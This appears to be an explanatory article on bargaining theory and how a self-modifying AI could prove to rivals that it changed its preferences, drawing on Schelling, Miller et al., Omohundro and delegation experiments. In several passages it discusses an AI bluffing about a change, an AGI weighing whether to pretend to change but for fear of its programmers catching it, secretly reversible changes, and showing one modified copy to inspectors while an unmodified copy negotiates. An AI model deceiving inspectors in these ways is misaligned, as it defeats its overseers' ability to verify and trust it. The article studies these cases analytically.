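# How an AI could prove to rivals that it has changed its own preferences

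## Why an AI might change its own preferences before bargaining

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a step a party takes to limit its own later choices in order to get better terms from another. A person might sign a contract with a penalty clause, or send a lawyer with fixed instructions. An artificial intelligence (AI) able to rewrite its own program could also change what it wants, so that it no longer prefers a poor deal to no deal. This is a preference modification. It improves the terms only if the other party believes that the change is real and will last, so the problem is largely one of evidence. The prover is the AI that claims to have changed and offers evidence of it, and the opponent is the party that bargains with it and must judge that evidence.

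Most writing on the subject is theoretical and concerns hypothetical agents whose goals take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it.

### Offers, threats and a split of $100

Two parties bargain when both could gain from an agreement but they disagree about which one to make. A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if the talks fail, and it has no reason to accept less. Suppose two agents must divide $100 and get nothing unless they agree. Both disagreement payoffs are then zero, so both agents do better under any split that gives each of them something than they would if the talks failed. Many splits meet that condition, and it doesn't determine which one they should choose. Wherever they settle, at least one agent would have given up a little more to save the deal, and the other agent knows this.

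An agent can push for a better deal by threatening to walk away, but game theorists call the threat non-credible if the agent will have no interest in carrying it out when the time comes. Suppose one agent announces that it will refuse anything under $80, and the other offers $50 anyway. The first agent must now choose between $50 and nothing, so it takes the $50. The other agent could foresee this, so the announcement made no difference. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling's remedy is for the agent to bind itself, because "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

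Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) applied the point to machines in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) In their version of the $100 split, one agent has a utility function under which getting less than $80 is a disaster. They argued that the other agent would probably hand over the $80.

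In a simplified version, the opponent makes one offer, either resisting by offering $50 or conceding by offering $80. An ordinary agent accepts either offer. A modified agent has a firm demand, which is a share below which it prefers no agreement. Here that share is $80.

| | Opponent resists (offers $50) | Opponent concedes (offers $80) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Agent $50, opponent $50 | Agent $80, opponent $20 |
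| Modified agent | Agent $0, opponent $0 | Agent $80, opponent $20 |

An opponent that knows it faces an ordinary agent resists, because $50 is better than $20. If it knows that the agent has changed, it concedes, because $20 is better than nothing. A modification that the opponent recognises therefore raises the agent's share from $50 to $80. The limit of two offers is a simplification. If the opponent could name any final figure, it might offer a single dollar to an agent that cares only about money. The $50 stands for whatever terms the agent would get without the change.

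The table counts the agent's gains in dollars, as its old preferences do, because the agent still has those preferences when it decides whether to change them. Under its new preferences, getting $50 would be worse than getting nothing.

### Why an agent normally keeps its goals

An agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), called the tendency to preserve them "goal-content integrity." The argument doesn't apply to subgoals, which often change as the agent learns more.

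Miller and colleagues illustrate the logic with a machine that wants paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, so it keeps wanting paperclips. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described a chess robot that resists being made to care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

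Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) formalizes the argument, proving that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain by that function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the changes an agent makes depend on its design. If an agent scores each future by whatever utility function it will have at that point, its best plan is to install a function that gives every outcome the highest score. Such an agent could solve the $100 problem by changing its preferences to favor whatever it was going to get anyway. An agent that fails to foresee how a change will affect its later actions is indifferent to changes and may damage itself by accident. An agent that foresees these effects and judges them by its current utility function makes only changes that keep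 its later actions optimal by that function.

That last theorem assumes that what the agent observes in its environment does not depend on whether it has modified itself. Everitt and colleagues describe this assumption as mainly technical, and reasonable where the agent's internals have some integrity. In the $100 split, however, the agent observes the offer. If the opponent can look inside the agent, and offers $80 to one with a firm demand and $50 to one without, the observation does depend on the modification. So the theorem does not seem to cover this case, and an agent that is careful about its goals might still choose to change them.

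### The exception for agents that others can see

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions, but discussed some exceptions that will want to modify them. He went through the exceptions again in a conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). One is an agent whose utility function refers to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for storing a particular value. Another is an agent whose utility function takes a lot of resources to store, so it deletes parts it expects never to use. He thought both were unlikely in practice. He was more interested in an exception he credited to Carl Shulman. In a conflict, an agent might give itself a preference for retribution, even when retaliating would leave it worse off, and reveal this preference to a potential attacker.

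Miller and colleagues quote at length a passage from the 2008 version of Omohundro's paper. In it, an agent adds a term favouring revenge to its utility function, and an opponent convinced that the term is there may decide not to attack. Omohundro warned that "the agent's revelation of its utility must be believable to the opponent," and that this requirement creates complications, which he did not work out there.

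In Bostrom's cooperative version, potential partners may turn down a good deal because they cannot trust an agent to keep its side. The agent might then adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let the partners verify that it has done so. Tobias Baumann proposed one defensive version in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, in which an agent adds a "meaningless" goal to its utility function in the hope that extortionists will threaten that goal instead of the ones it really cares about.

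How often such situations would arise is a matter of dispute. Omohundro called them "rare and artificial", although on the same page he described a bankrupt system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products and a defeated military system that accepts new goals to escape destruction. Miller and colleagues believe there are a vast number of them. Much of the difference comes down to the company the agent keeps, as their three conditions for a change make plain:

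1. The agent expects to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it changes that function.
2. The agent cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

Miller and colleagues think the expected gain is probably both necessary and sufficient by itself. Such a gain is likely to exist when the other two conditions hold. A machine that quickly became the most powerful agent anywhere would have little reason to care how others treated it, and so little reason to change. In the $100 split, by contrast, the prover depends entirely on the opponent's offer. Its gain from changing is the increase from $50 to $80, which depends on others being able to see its utility function. Observability is the probability that the opponent learns the prover's true preferences before making its offer. If observability is zero, the change gains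 the prover nothing.

### Why not keep the old goals and act as if they had changed?

The condition about expected gain can look like a contradiction, as Miller and colleagues point out. Let U be the old utility function and U′ the new one, and let π and π′ be the best behaviour under each. If switching to U′ is a gain as judged by U, then π′ must do better than π as judged by U. But π was supposed to be the best behaviour under U. Why does the agent not keep U and follow π′?

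They answer that the best behaviour under a utility function U may include changing U. They imagine a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions, who will shoot unless the scanner finds a new one. Behaving as if U had changed would not help, because the scanner reads the utility function itself.

The $100 split works the same way. Suppose an agent keeps its old preferences and merely resolves to refuse $50. The opponent inspects it, finds that it prefers $50 to nothing, and offers $50. By its own preferences, the agent should then accept, since refusing would leave it with nothing. Whether it accepts or refuses, it is not offered $80, because the opponent set the offer before seeing how the agent would behave. When a modification succeeds, the agent is offered $80 and accepts it, just as an ordinary agent would, so the opponent never sees it refuse. The two agents differ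 only in what they would have done with $50, and in a single encounter the opponent has to learn that from whatever inside the agent determines its choice.

Unlike in bargaining, pretending to have new preferences is enough in some settings. Bostrom considers an agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. It might adopt altruistic goals towards them, as a sign that they will do the same. But he notes that it could get an equivalent result by always acting as if it had those goals. This works because the evidence comes from the agent's conduct, and nobody inspects its goals.

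In their answer, Miller and colleagues assume that the agent decides one act at a time. Some theorists favour agents that choose a whole policy and keep to it, as in functional decision theory. Such an agent might refuse $50 without changing its preferences, because opponents who can predict such refusals will offer $80. Miller and colleagues grant that the choice of decision theory probably matters for cases such as blackmail, but they leave the question aside. An opponent facing a policy-choosing agent would have much the same task, but would have to verify how the agent decides as well as what it wants.

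### Promises, bluffs, reputations and delegates

A promise or a threat states what an agent will do without changing what it wants. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an AGI promises to reward a woman named Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AGI gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice expects this, so she treats it badly. The promise would have worked if the AGI had visibly given itself a strong dislike of breaking its word.

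Judged by an AI's old preferences, falsely claiming to have changed them is at least as good as actually changing them, provided the opponent believes the claim. Both bring $80 if the opponent concedes. If the opponent resists, the bluffer can still take $50, while the modified agent gets nothing. Miller and colleagues accept that an agent would therefore rather deceive others than actually change, and that others, knowing this, will look for evidence that is hard to fake. In the story that opens their paper, a paperclip-making AGI considers merely pretending to change but drops the idea because its programmers would probably catch it. A real change that it could secretly reverse would tempt it for similar reasons.

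Reputation can lead an agent to keep its promises without changing its preferences, if the agent expects enough future dealings to make honesty worthwhile. It doesn't help in a single encounter between strangers, or when the immediate gain from cheating is large enough. Miller and colleagues add that the ability to self-modify weakens the effect of reputation. An AGI that has publicly broken a promise could restore trust by rewriting itself, so it has less reason to protect its reputation, and its partners will give less weight to a good record.

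A bargainer could also send a tough delegate, a negotiator whose instructions or temperament rule out anything under $80. The bargainer's own preferences stay the same, however, and it may change the delegate's instructions if the talks stall. The opponent therefore needs to know about the bargainer's power to intervene as well as the delegate's resolve. The distinction between delegating and changing one's own preferences is less sharp for software than for people. An AI could build a second AI with a firm demand, give it sole authority over the $100, and destroy its own means of recalling it. For bargaining purposes, that would be very close to changing its own preferences.

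### Making a divisible prize indivisible

Some stakes cannot be divided, such as a single office sought by two candidates, and if neither side will accept anything in its place, no compromise is possible. Money is the standard example of a divisible stake, since the parties can always move the split by another dollar. An agent that modifies itself to demand at least $80 of $100 gives up that flexibility by choice. The money is as divisible as before, but the agent now treats its first $80 as indivisible, so it rejects $79 just as it rejects $50. Before the change, both sides preferred almost any split to failure. Now they both prefer a deal to failure only if it gives the agent at least $80, so the opponent can no longer reach agreement by offering an even split.

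An agent with a standing offer of $80 from somebody else would understandably be just as stubborn. Miller and colleagues concede that blackmail is hard to distinguish from a reasonable demand. They write that a demand for $80 seems close to blackmail, but ask how it differs from a reasonable request for $50, or from a barista's refusal to sell a latte for less than $3.95. One difference is that if the talks fail, the agent with a standing offer can collect its $80. The modified agent has only a self-imposed dislike of smaller shares, and by its old preferences it has lost $50. If the opponent has made the same change to itself, both get nothing.

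## Why a change nobody can see gains nothing

An agent that secretly gives itself a firm demand takes on all the risk of the change without any of the benefit. In the $100 split, the opponent assumes it is an ordinary agent and offers $50. The agent now prefers nothing to $50, so it refuses, and both sides get nothing, whereas the agent would have received $50 without the change.

A secret change is the opposite of a bluff, because the agent has the demand but doesn't claim to have it. Announcing the change without proof would help little, since an agent that hasn't changed could make the same announcement, and an opponent that knows this will ignore it.

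### The argument, premise by premise

1. The opponent chooses its offer according to what it believes about the agent.
2. A change that the opponent cannot detect does not alter what it believes.
3. The agent therefore gets the same offer whether or not it has changed.
4. An agent with its old preferences already gives the best reply to any offer, as those preferences judge it. A changed agent gives either the same reply or a worse one.

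An unseen change can therefore never raise the agent's payoff in dollars. If the offer is $80 or more, both kinds of agent accept, so the change makes no difference. If the offer is lower, the changed agent loses money by refusing what the ordinary agent would accept.

An opponent might detect the change by inspecting the agent, by hearing of it from someone it trusts, or by watching the agent turn down earlier offers. If the talks allow another round, an agent that has refused $50 may get a better offer, because the refusal is evidence of the change. But an agent that hasn't changed its preferences could also refuse once to get a better offer, and every refusal risks losing the deal.

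The argument also does not specify what the opponent initially believed. If the opponent already expects a firm demand, perhaps because it thinks most agents have one, it will offer everyone $80, and a secret change will cost the agent nothing. Most of the serious disagreement in the literature is about this case.

### How sure the opponent must be, and how often it must see

Real opponents will often have some chance of seeing the change, but no certainty. Let p be the probability that the opponent sees it, and suppose the opponent otherwise assumes that it faces an ordinary agent. A changed agent gets $80 if the opponent sees the change and nothing if it doesn't, for an average of 80p dollars. An ordinary agent gets $50. The agent therefore gains from changing only if 80p is greater than 50, which means p must exceed 0.625.

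Suppose an opponent can't see the agent's preferences clearly and believes with probability c that they have changed. If it concedes, it keeps $20. If it resists, it gets $50 from an ordinary agent and nothing from a changed one, so resisting is worth $50(1 − c) on average. It concedes when 20 is greater than 50(1 − c), which means c must exceed 0.6.

The agent needs the 0.625 threshold to decide whether to change, and the opponent needs the 0.6 threshold to decide whether to yield. The two numbers are close only by coincidence. For a firm demand of D dollars, where the opponent chooses between offering D and offering $50, p must exceed 50/D and c must exceed (D − 50)/50.

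| Firm demand | Change pays if p exceeds | Opponent concedes if c exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| $70 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| $80 | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| $90 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

An agent still needs proof if it asks for less. An opponent needs little persuading to give up $60, but the agent is risking $50 to gain $10, so it needs to be confident that the opponent will see the change. A larger demand is a better gamble if the opponent sees the change clearly, but an opponent that is only fairly sure of the change will resist. These figures assume that both sides value money in proportion to its amount. A more cautious agent would want a higher p, and a more cautious opponent would give way at a lower c.

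### Contracts that rivals cannot read

Economists came across this problem in the theory of strategic delegation, which studies what a party (the principal) can gain by sending a delegate whose incentives differ from its own. In *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, Koçkesen and Ok (2002) noted that almost all applications of the theory assumed that rivals could observe the delegate's contract, although in most real transactions they can't.

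Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a principal's contract with a delegate still works as a commitment when rivals cannot observe it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Katz argued that hidden contracts do not alter the Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows two things: that some contract would make the delegate act just as the principal wishes, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Under these conditions, if a game has only one Nash equilibrium, sending a delegate with a hidden contract does not change the outcome. A rival that cannot read the contract will not respond to it, so the principal does best with a delegate who plays exactly as the principal would have.

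Katz thought that his conditions would usually fail in practice, and that contracts could then commit a delegate as a side effect. For example, a company might pay its negotiator a bonus only on sales above a certain price, to make him work harder. A buyer who knows the trade could guess at the bonus without reading the contract, and would expect the negotiator to hold out. The guess is reasonable because the company had a reason to offer the bonus whether or not the buyer saw it. An AI that would change its preferences only to win a negotiation has no such independent reason, so an opponent has less cause to assume that it changed them.

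Katz's result is about Nash equilibrium outcomes, which leaves a gap. The $100 split has more than one Nash equilibrium. In one, the agent would refuse anything below $80 and the opponent offers $80. The opponent cannot gain by offering less, and the agent never has to carry out its refusal. Game theorists normally discard this outcome because the refusal isn't credible. They look instead for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan remains its best choice at every point the game could reach. Katz's result does not settle whether a hidden change could make the $80 outcome credible.

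### A hard line that the opponent already expects

Suppose the opponent believes, without having looked, that the agent has probably changed its preferences to firmly demand $80. If the opponent's confidence is above 0.6, it offers $80. An agent that has changed accepts, so the opponent's belief was correct and neither side has a reason to act differently. The change gets the agent $80 even though nobody saw it.

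*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which delegation benefits a player in this way even though the other side cannot observe it and the players are free to play for themselves. Whether it helps depends on the chance that the other side observes it, whether the parties meet repeatedly, and the type of delegation. A principal can either set a delegate's incentives and let it decide, or dictate its decisions. Modifying an agent's preferences resembles setting incentives, because the agent still decides for itself whether to accept an offer, but with different wants.

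In an example from Koçkesen and Ok, player 1 makes player 2 either a low offer, which gives player 1 $5 and player 2 $1, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If player 2 rejects the offer, both get nothing. This is an ultimatum game, in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. Player 2 would accept the low offer if he played for himself, so player 1 makes that offer. Player 2 can also pay to hire a delegate under one of two contracts. The tough contract rewards the delegate for rejecting the low offer and accepting the high one, while the weak contract rewards accepting either.

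If player 1 could read the contract, player 2 would choose the tough one and get the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok let player 1 see only whether there is a delegate. They found two kinds of equilibrium. In one, player 2 hires nobody, because player 1 would suspect a weak contract and might well make the low offer anyway. In the other, player 2 hires a delegate, and player 1 makes the high offer because he thinks the contract is tough with probability at least 4/5. The 4/5 comes from the same calculation as the 0.6 above. Here player 1 chooses between a certain $1 and a chance of $5.

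They argued that the equilibrium with the delegate is the more reasonable one. Hiring costs money, and a weak delegate would do no more than accept the offer that player 2 could have accepted himself. So a player 1 who unexpectedly meets a delegate should infer that the contract is tough. Game theorists call this forward induction, in which an observer infers a player's intentions from the costs that player has already chosen to bear. Koçkesen and Ok proved a similar result for a wide class of games, using a related restriction on what players may believe after a surprise. Their result requires that hiring be cheap enough to be worthwhile and that the principal and delegate not renegotiate once play has begun.

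An opponent could apply this reasoning to an AI that has visibly used a lot of resources to rewrite itself, even without knowing what the rewrite changed. The opponent could infer that the AI would only use so many resources to toughen its position. But this inference depends on the opponent seeing that the resources were used. It is also much weaker for software than for a negotiator hired for the occasion. An AI may rewrite itself often, using few resources, for reasons unrelated to bargaining, and an opponent that knows this can conclude very little from one more rewrite.

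Even if the opponent expects a hard line, the agent has little reason to adopt one. An ordinary agent gets the same $80 offer and can still take $50 if the opponent resists. If opponents concede nine times in ten, changed agents average $72 and ordinary agents average $77. Every agent would therefore like opponents to believe that agents have changed, but would rather stay unchanged itself. If opponents work this out, they become less confident that an agent has changed. Once that confidence falls below 0.6, they offer $50, and any agent that did change gets nothing.

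The delegates have the same weakness. When player 1 makes the high offer to anyone who sends a delegate, player 2 earns as much with a weak contract as with a tough one, and the weak contract is better for him if player 1 makes the low offer by mistake. Koçkesen and Ok observe that both kinds of equilibrium pass a standard test of robustness to small mistakes. But the test only requires that the strategies remain optimal under some pattern of mistakes, and a tough contract does worse than a weak one if player 1 makes the mistakes.

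Even a small chance of inspection can make the change worthwhile. Suppose the opponent concedes by default, and offers $50 only if it looks inside the agent and finds the old preferences. If it gets a clear look one time in ten, a changed agent receives $80 every time and an ordinary agent averages $77, so the change gains $3. The change is still worthwhile if the opponent sometimes resists an agent it couldn't inspect, as long as it does so in fewer than one case in fifteen. The requirement that p exceed 0.625 therefore applies to an opponent that assumes agents are ordinary until it sees otherwise. If the opponent instead assumes they have changed, the change is worthwhile at a far lower p. An AI dealing with a rival that has never met a modified agent probably faces the higher requirement.

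The theory also doesn't explain how the opponent would come to expect $80 in particular. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* extends the analysis to games in which both sides can sign hidden contracts. Any Nash equilibrium outcome can then arise, as long as it gives each side more than it could guarantee itself alone. Neither party to the $100 split can guarantee itself anything, so the theory gives no reason to expect a division of $80 to $20 rather than $50 to $50 or $20 to $80. Hidden commitments can sustain an expectation that everyone already shares, but the agent would still have to create that expectation.

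### Which preferences survive

Evolutionary models help show how long a hidden hard-line preference would last. In the indirect evolutionary approach, agents act on their preferences, but their real payoffs determine which preferences spread. For example, an excessive desire for revenge will become more common only if players who act on it earn more money than others. Self-modification is similar because the agent acts on its new preferences but judges the change by its old ones.

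Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, studied the case in which players can see each other's preferences. They proved that in almost every game of a broad class, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences, some amount of distortion makes the player better off. Their proof separates two effects. Let x be the player's own action, y the rival's action, and t the size of the distortion. If Π(x, y) is the player's real payoff, a small distortion changes it at the rate

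(∂Π/∂x)(dx/dt) + (∂Π/∂y)(dy/dt).

The product on the left is the direct effect of the player acting differently. It is zero at the start because an undistorted player has already chosen the x that maximises its payoff, and tiny departures from a maximum barely change the payoff. The product on the right is the effect of the rival acting differently in response, and it is almost never zero. But if the rival cannot see the distortion, dy/dt is zero, so the benefit disappears and any sizeable distortion only lowers the player's payoff.

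According to Heifetz and colleagues, several papers found that plain payoff maximisation is evolutionarily stable when preferences are completely unobservable, including Ely and Yilankaya's *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (2001) and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). An early version of the work by Dekel and colleagues found that this stability can fail when players can see each other's preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, each player gains by betraying the other, but both lose if both do it. When preferences are visible, a population whose members care only about their own payoffs does not remain stable at mutual betrayal.

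Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, comes closest to the $100 split. In the ultimatum game, evolutionary selection eliminates all tough behaviour unless the proposer directly observes that the responder has committed itself to rejecting low offers. (Toughness does survive, and may waste almost the entire prize, in a two-stage game where both sides make demands.)

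This could happen in a large population of agents splitting $100 with opponents who cannot tell them apart and so make them all the same offer. While more than 60% of the agents are tough, the usual offer is $80, and every agent accepts it. But occasionally an opponent offers $50, and only the ordinary agents profit. Their share of the population grows until fewer than 60% of agents are tough. The usual offer then drops to $50, and the remaining tough agents earn nothing. So toughness that pays off only because opponents expect it could last for some time and then end suddenly.

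Models of this kind usually assume that agents always play a Nash equilibrium according to their own preferences, which restricts the strategies available to them, as DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton point out in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. The models' findings may not hold without that assumption. This matters for AI because an AI that chooses whole policies, for instance, might act tough without changing its preferences.

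### Rare glimpses and weak signals

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel also asked what happens when players see each other's preferences imperfectly. They could not prove a general theorem, because such games tend to have many equilibria with no clear way to choose among them. Instead they analysed one example with a single equilibrium. A player that picks the number x when its rival picks y earns (α − by − x)x. The players are roughly like two firms deciding how much to produce, and if b is positive, each firm's output lowers the price the other can charge. A player may also have a bias t, which makes it overrate the return on its own output and act as though it earned an extra tx.

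With α = 15 and b = 0.5, two unbiased players each choose 6 and earn 36. If one has a bias of 1 and its rival can see this, the biased player chooses 6.53, the rival cuts back to 5.87, and the biased player earns 36.15. If the rival cannot see the bias, it stays at 6, and the biased player earns only 35.75. Assuming a rival who cannot see the bias believes there is none, a bias of 1 raises expected earnings only if the chance of being seen is above about 0.62. With a bias of 0.1, the gain when seen is about 0.0375 and the loss when unseen is only 0.0025, so a chance above about 0.06 is enough. For any chance of being seen above zero, a small enough bias raises expected earnings.

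Heifetz and colleagues proved that biases in this example don't die out when each player sees the other's bias with random error, as long as the error has a maximum size. They report similar results when players fail to see each other's preferences in a certain fraction of encounters.

This result does not carry over to a firm demand, though it looks encouraging for an agent that can offer only partial evidence. The example works because an agent with a small bias loses very little when the rival misses it. An agent that demands even $51 loses the entire $50 when the rival misses the changed preference, so it gains only if p exceeds 0.98. The general theorem about visible preferences also requires choices that can vary by small amounts, while the agent in the $100 split can only accept or refuse.

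An opponent might see an agent's preferences perfectly but rarely, or might often receive a signal that reveals very little about them. Dekel and colleagues found that even a very small chance of seeing an opponent's preferences perfectly can destabilize a strict Nash equilibrium, one in which any player who deviates alone does strictly worse. By contrast, Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, proved that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, however often players receive it.

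A simple coordination game shows why rare but perfect recognition can be so powerful. Two players earn 1 each if both follow an old convention, 2 each if both follow a new one, and nothing if they fail to match. Some newcomers follow the old convention unless they recognise each other, in which case both switch. They lose nothing in ordinary encounters and gain whenever they recognise each other, however rarely that happens. But if they could barely tell newcomers from anyone else, they would often switch alone and earn nothing.

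In the $100 split, a weak signal fails because it doesn't raise the opponent's confidence that the agent has changed above 60%, the point at which the opponent would concede. Suppose that confidence starts at 10%, and the opponent uses a test that 55% of changed agents and 45% of ordinary agents pass. A pass raises its confidence to only about 12%, so it still offers $50, as it would after a fail. For a single pass to raise its confidence above 60%, changed agents would have to be more than 13.5 times as likely to pass as ordinary ones, which is hard to achieve if ordinary agents are trying to fake the result.

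The change fails for a different reason when the opponent sees it perfectly but rarely. If the opponent sees it one time in twenty and otherwise offers $50, the changed agent averages $4 because it refuses the $50 offers. Unlike the newcomers in the coordination game, it can't behave like everyone else the rest of the time.

The agent might get around this by making the demand conditional, so that it refuses less than $80 only from an opponent that has verified the demand. If the agent could reliably tell when that had happened, it would get either $80 or $50, and it would gain from the change at any p above zero. But the opponent would get $20 if it verified the demand and $50 if it didn't, so it would have an incentive not to verify.

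### What people do in experiments

In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) ran an ultimatum game in which the players could bargain through delegates. When the responder used a delegate and the delegation was unobserved, the responder's share fell, because proposers took the delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. Under the forward-induction argument, a proposer who meets a delegate with hidden instructions should instead expect toughness and offer more.

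When the other side could see how delegates would be paid, they did benefit whichever party sent them, according to a summary in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025). Commitment may not explain all of this benefit. Fershtman and Gneezy found that proposers also gained from using a delegate, whether using one was required or optional, although proposers don't need a commitment device. People evidently respond to intermediaries for other reasons too, and some of those may have contributed to the responders' losses.

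Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment tests the effect of visibility without delegates. They had 288 students at Jena divide 12 euros in pairs, over 16 rounds with a new partner each time. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder set a minimum acceptable offer, and the proposer then made an offer without knowing the minimum. In another, the proposer saw the minimum first, and the responder could not go below it. A third version allowed both sides to commit.

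If players were selfish and fully rational, the proposer would get all 12 euros when the responder's minimum is hidden, and the responder would get 10 when it is visible. The actual difference was smaller but in the same direction. Chlaß and Miettinen estimated that by the final round responders earned about 3.6 euros with a hidden minimum and 5.9 with a visible one. Responders also set visible minimums about 2.7 euros higher than hidden ones. Hidden minimums fell by about 0.04 euros a round as players gained experience, while visible ones did not. This fits the prediction that toughness tends to die out when others can't see it.

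Almost none of the responders' gain came at the proposers' expense. Proposers earned about 5.9 euros when the minimum was hidden and 5.7 when it was visible, a difference that was not statistically significant. The extra money came from deals that would otherwise have failed. Agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely when proposers could see what responders would refuse. Hidden demands are bad for both sides in this respect, and an opponent may have its own reasons for wanting to know about them.

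Proposers who could not see the responder's minimum still offered about 40% of the money on average, far more than a purely selfish responder would need. Offering more was sensible because people are very likely to reject offers of 20% or less. Proposers know how people in general react to low offers, so even a responder who would secretly accept one euro gets the same generous treatment as everyone else. An AI that has just rewritten its preferences cannot count on a similar reputation unless its opponents already expect such changes from AIs like it.

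The experiment is weaker evidence about demands as high as $80 out of $100. Most responders with a visible minimum asked for about half, and nobody asked for the 10 euros that a selfish player would have demanded. Proposers also had no reason to doubt the minimums they saw, because the experiment's rules made them binding.

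## What exactly has to be proved

When an AI announces "I now have a non-negotiable demand", no experimenter's rules make the demand binding. The announcement combines at least five claims, and the demand can fail if even one of them is false.

### Five ways for a real demand to fail

The system that the opponent inspects must be the one that will bargain. Software is easy to copy, so a prover could modify one copy, open it to inspection, and leave an unmodified copy to respond to offers. Everything the opponent learned about the inspected copy would be true, but the negotiating copy would still accept $50. The copies could also differ without any bad faith. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, a 2020 preprint by Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, points out that an AGI operating across light-years would have to store its code in many places. The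 preprint uses this to explain why such an agent would find it hard to hide its preferences, but a change made in one place might also take years to reach the copy that is negotiating.

The prover must also refuse everything worth less than $80, whatever form it takes. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes how a negotiator committed to a wage figure gets a way out if the talks turn to fringe benefits with no clear wage equivalent. An opponent could similarly offer $50 and a favour, $80 payable in thirty years, or $80 now in return for $30 back in a later deal. It could also dispute what the demand means. Schelling's example is a commitment to a principle such as "productivity", which a clever opponent can show to be ambiguous until nobody can tell whether an offer complies. Finally, the prover must be certain to accept $80, because the opponent has less reason to concede if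 the prover might turn that down and ask for $90.

The prover has to show that nobody else can settle on its behalf. If a company owns the AI and would rather have $50 than nothing, the opponent can ignore the AI and call the company. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so it does better to take the small sum, and the buyer is then free to pay more. To prevent this, Schelling suggested betting with many people at once, so that bringing them all into the talks would cost too much.

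The prover's refusal has to last longer than the opponent is willing to wait, but not necessarily forever. In another version of the house sale, the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. That limit is fixed for a seller who must sell this week, but not for one who can wait for the next board meeting. Likewise, if the $100 disappears tonight, a preference that lasts until tomorrow is enough. A reversal, meaning a return to the old preferences after the opponent has accepted the proof, changes the bargain only if it comes before the deal is closed.

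Finally, the opponent must learn all this before it is itself bound. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, where each letter binds its writer when signed but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. If the opponent has already signed a letter refusing to give up more than $50 when the prover's evidence arrives, the two are stuck with incompatible positions and get nothing, however good the evidence is. Borrowing a phrase from accident law, Schelling said a commitment has to leave the other party the "last clear chance" to avoid the damage.

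### Preferences, policies and constraints

An agent's preferences are how it ranks outcomes. Its policy is its rule for responding to every offer it might receive. A constraint limits what it can do, whatever it wants.

The two versions of the house sale show why the difference matters. The bet works through the buyer's incentives, so the seller has to know what the house is worth to the buyer. If it is worth $20,000, paying even $16,001 would cost him $21,001 with the forfeit, so he refuses. If it were worth $25,000, he would pay up to $20,000 and accept losing the bet. The seller could not tell from a true report of the bet which of these buyers he was facing. With the board's agent, the seller doesn't need to know what anyone wants, because the agent has no power to pay more.

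The opponent in the $100 split needs to know what will happen if it offers $50. Proof of the prover's policy shows this directly. Proof of a constraint also shows it, if the constraint rules out accepting. Proof of a preference shows it only if we also assume that the prover will understand the offer, work out correctly which response best satisfies its preferences, and be free to act on the result.

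A true report of preferences is therefore unnecessary. Suppose the prover still prefers $50 to nothing, but a lock prevents it from accepting less than $80. An opponent that read only its preferences would offer $50 and lose the deal. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. A robber may be quite sure that the driver would rather open the truck than get hurt, but that does not help him. Preferences are an equally poor guide to what an agent will do if it keeps to a chosen policy.

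A true report of an AI's preferences is not enough either. Miller and colleagues suggest that a community of AGIs could submit to a program that evaluates their code and reveals only their utility functions. Even if that program never made a mistake, an opponent could not learn from its output which copy of the AI would bargain, whether an owner could overrule that copy, or how long its preferences would stay in place.

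The preference might also be too weak to make the prover hold out. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), a bargainer's ability to commit comes from the loss it would suffer by conceding. Suppose a prover values money as before but suffers a loss equivalent to $30 whenever it accepts less than $80. It would still accept $50, because it would come out $20 ahead, and it would refuse only offers below $30. To refuse every offer below $80, it needs a loss equivalent to at least $80. An opponent who knows that the prover hates to accept less than $80 therefore also needs to know how large the loss is.

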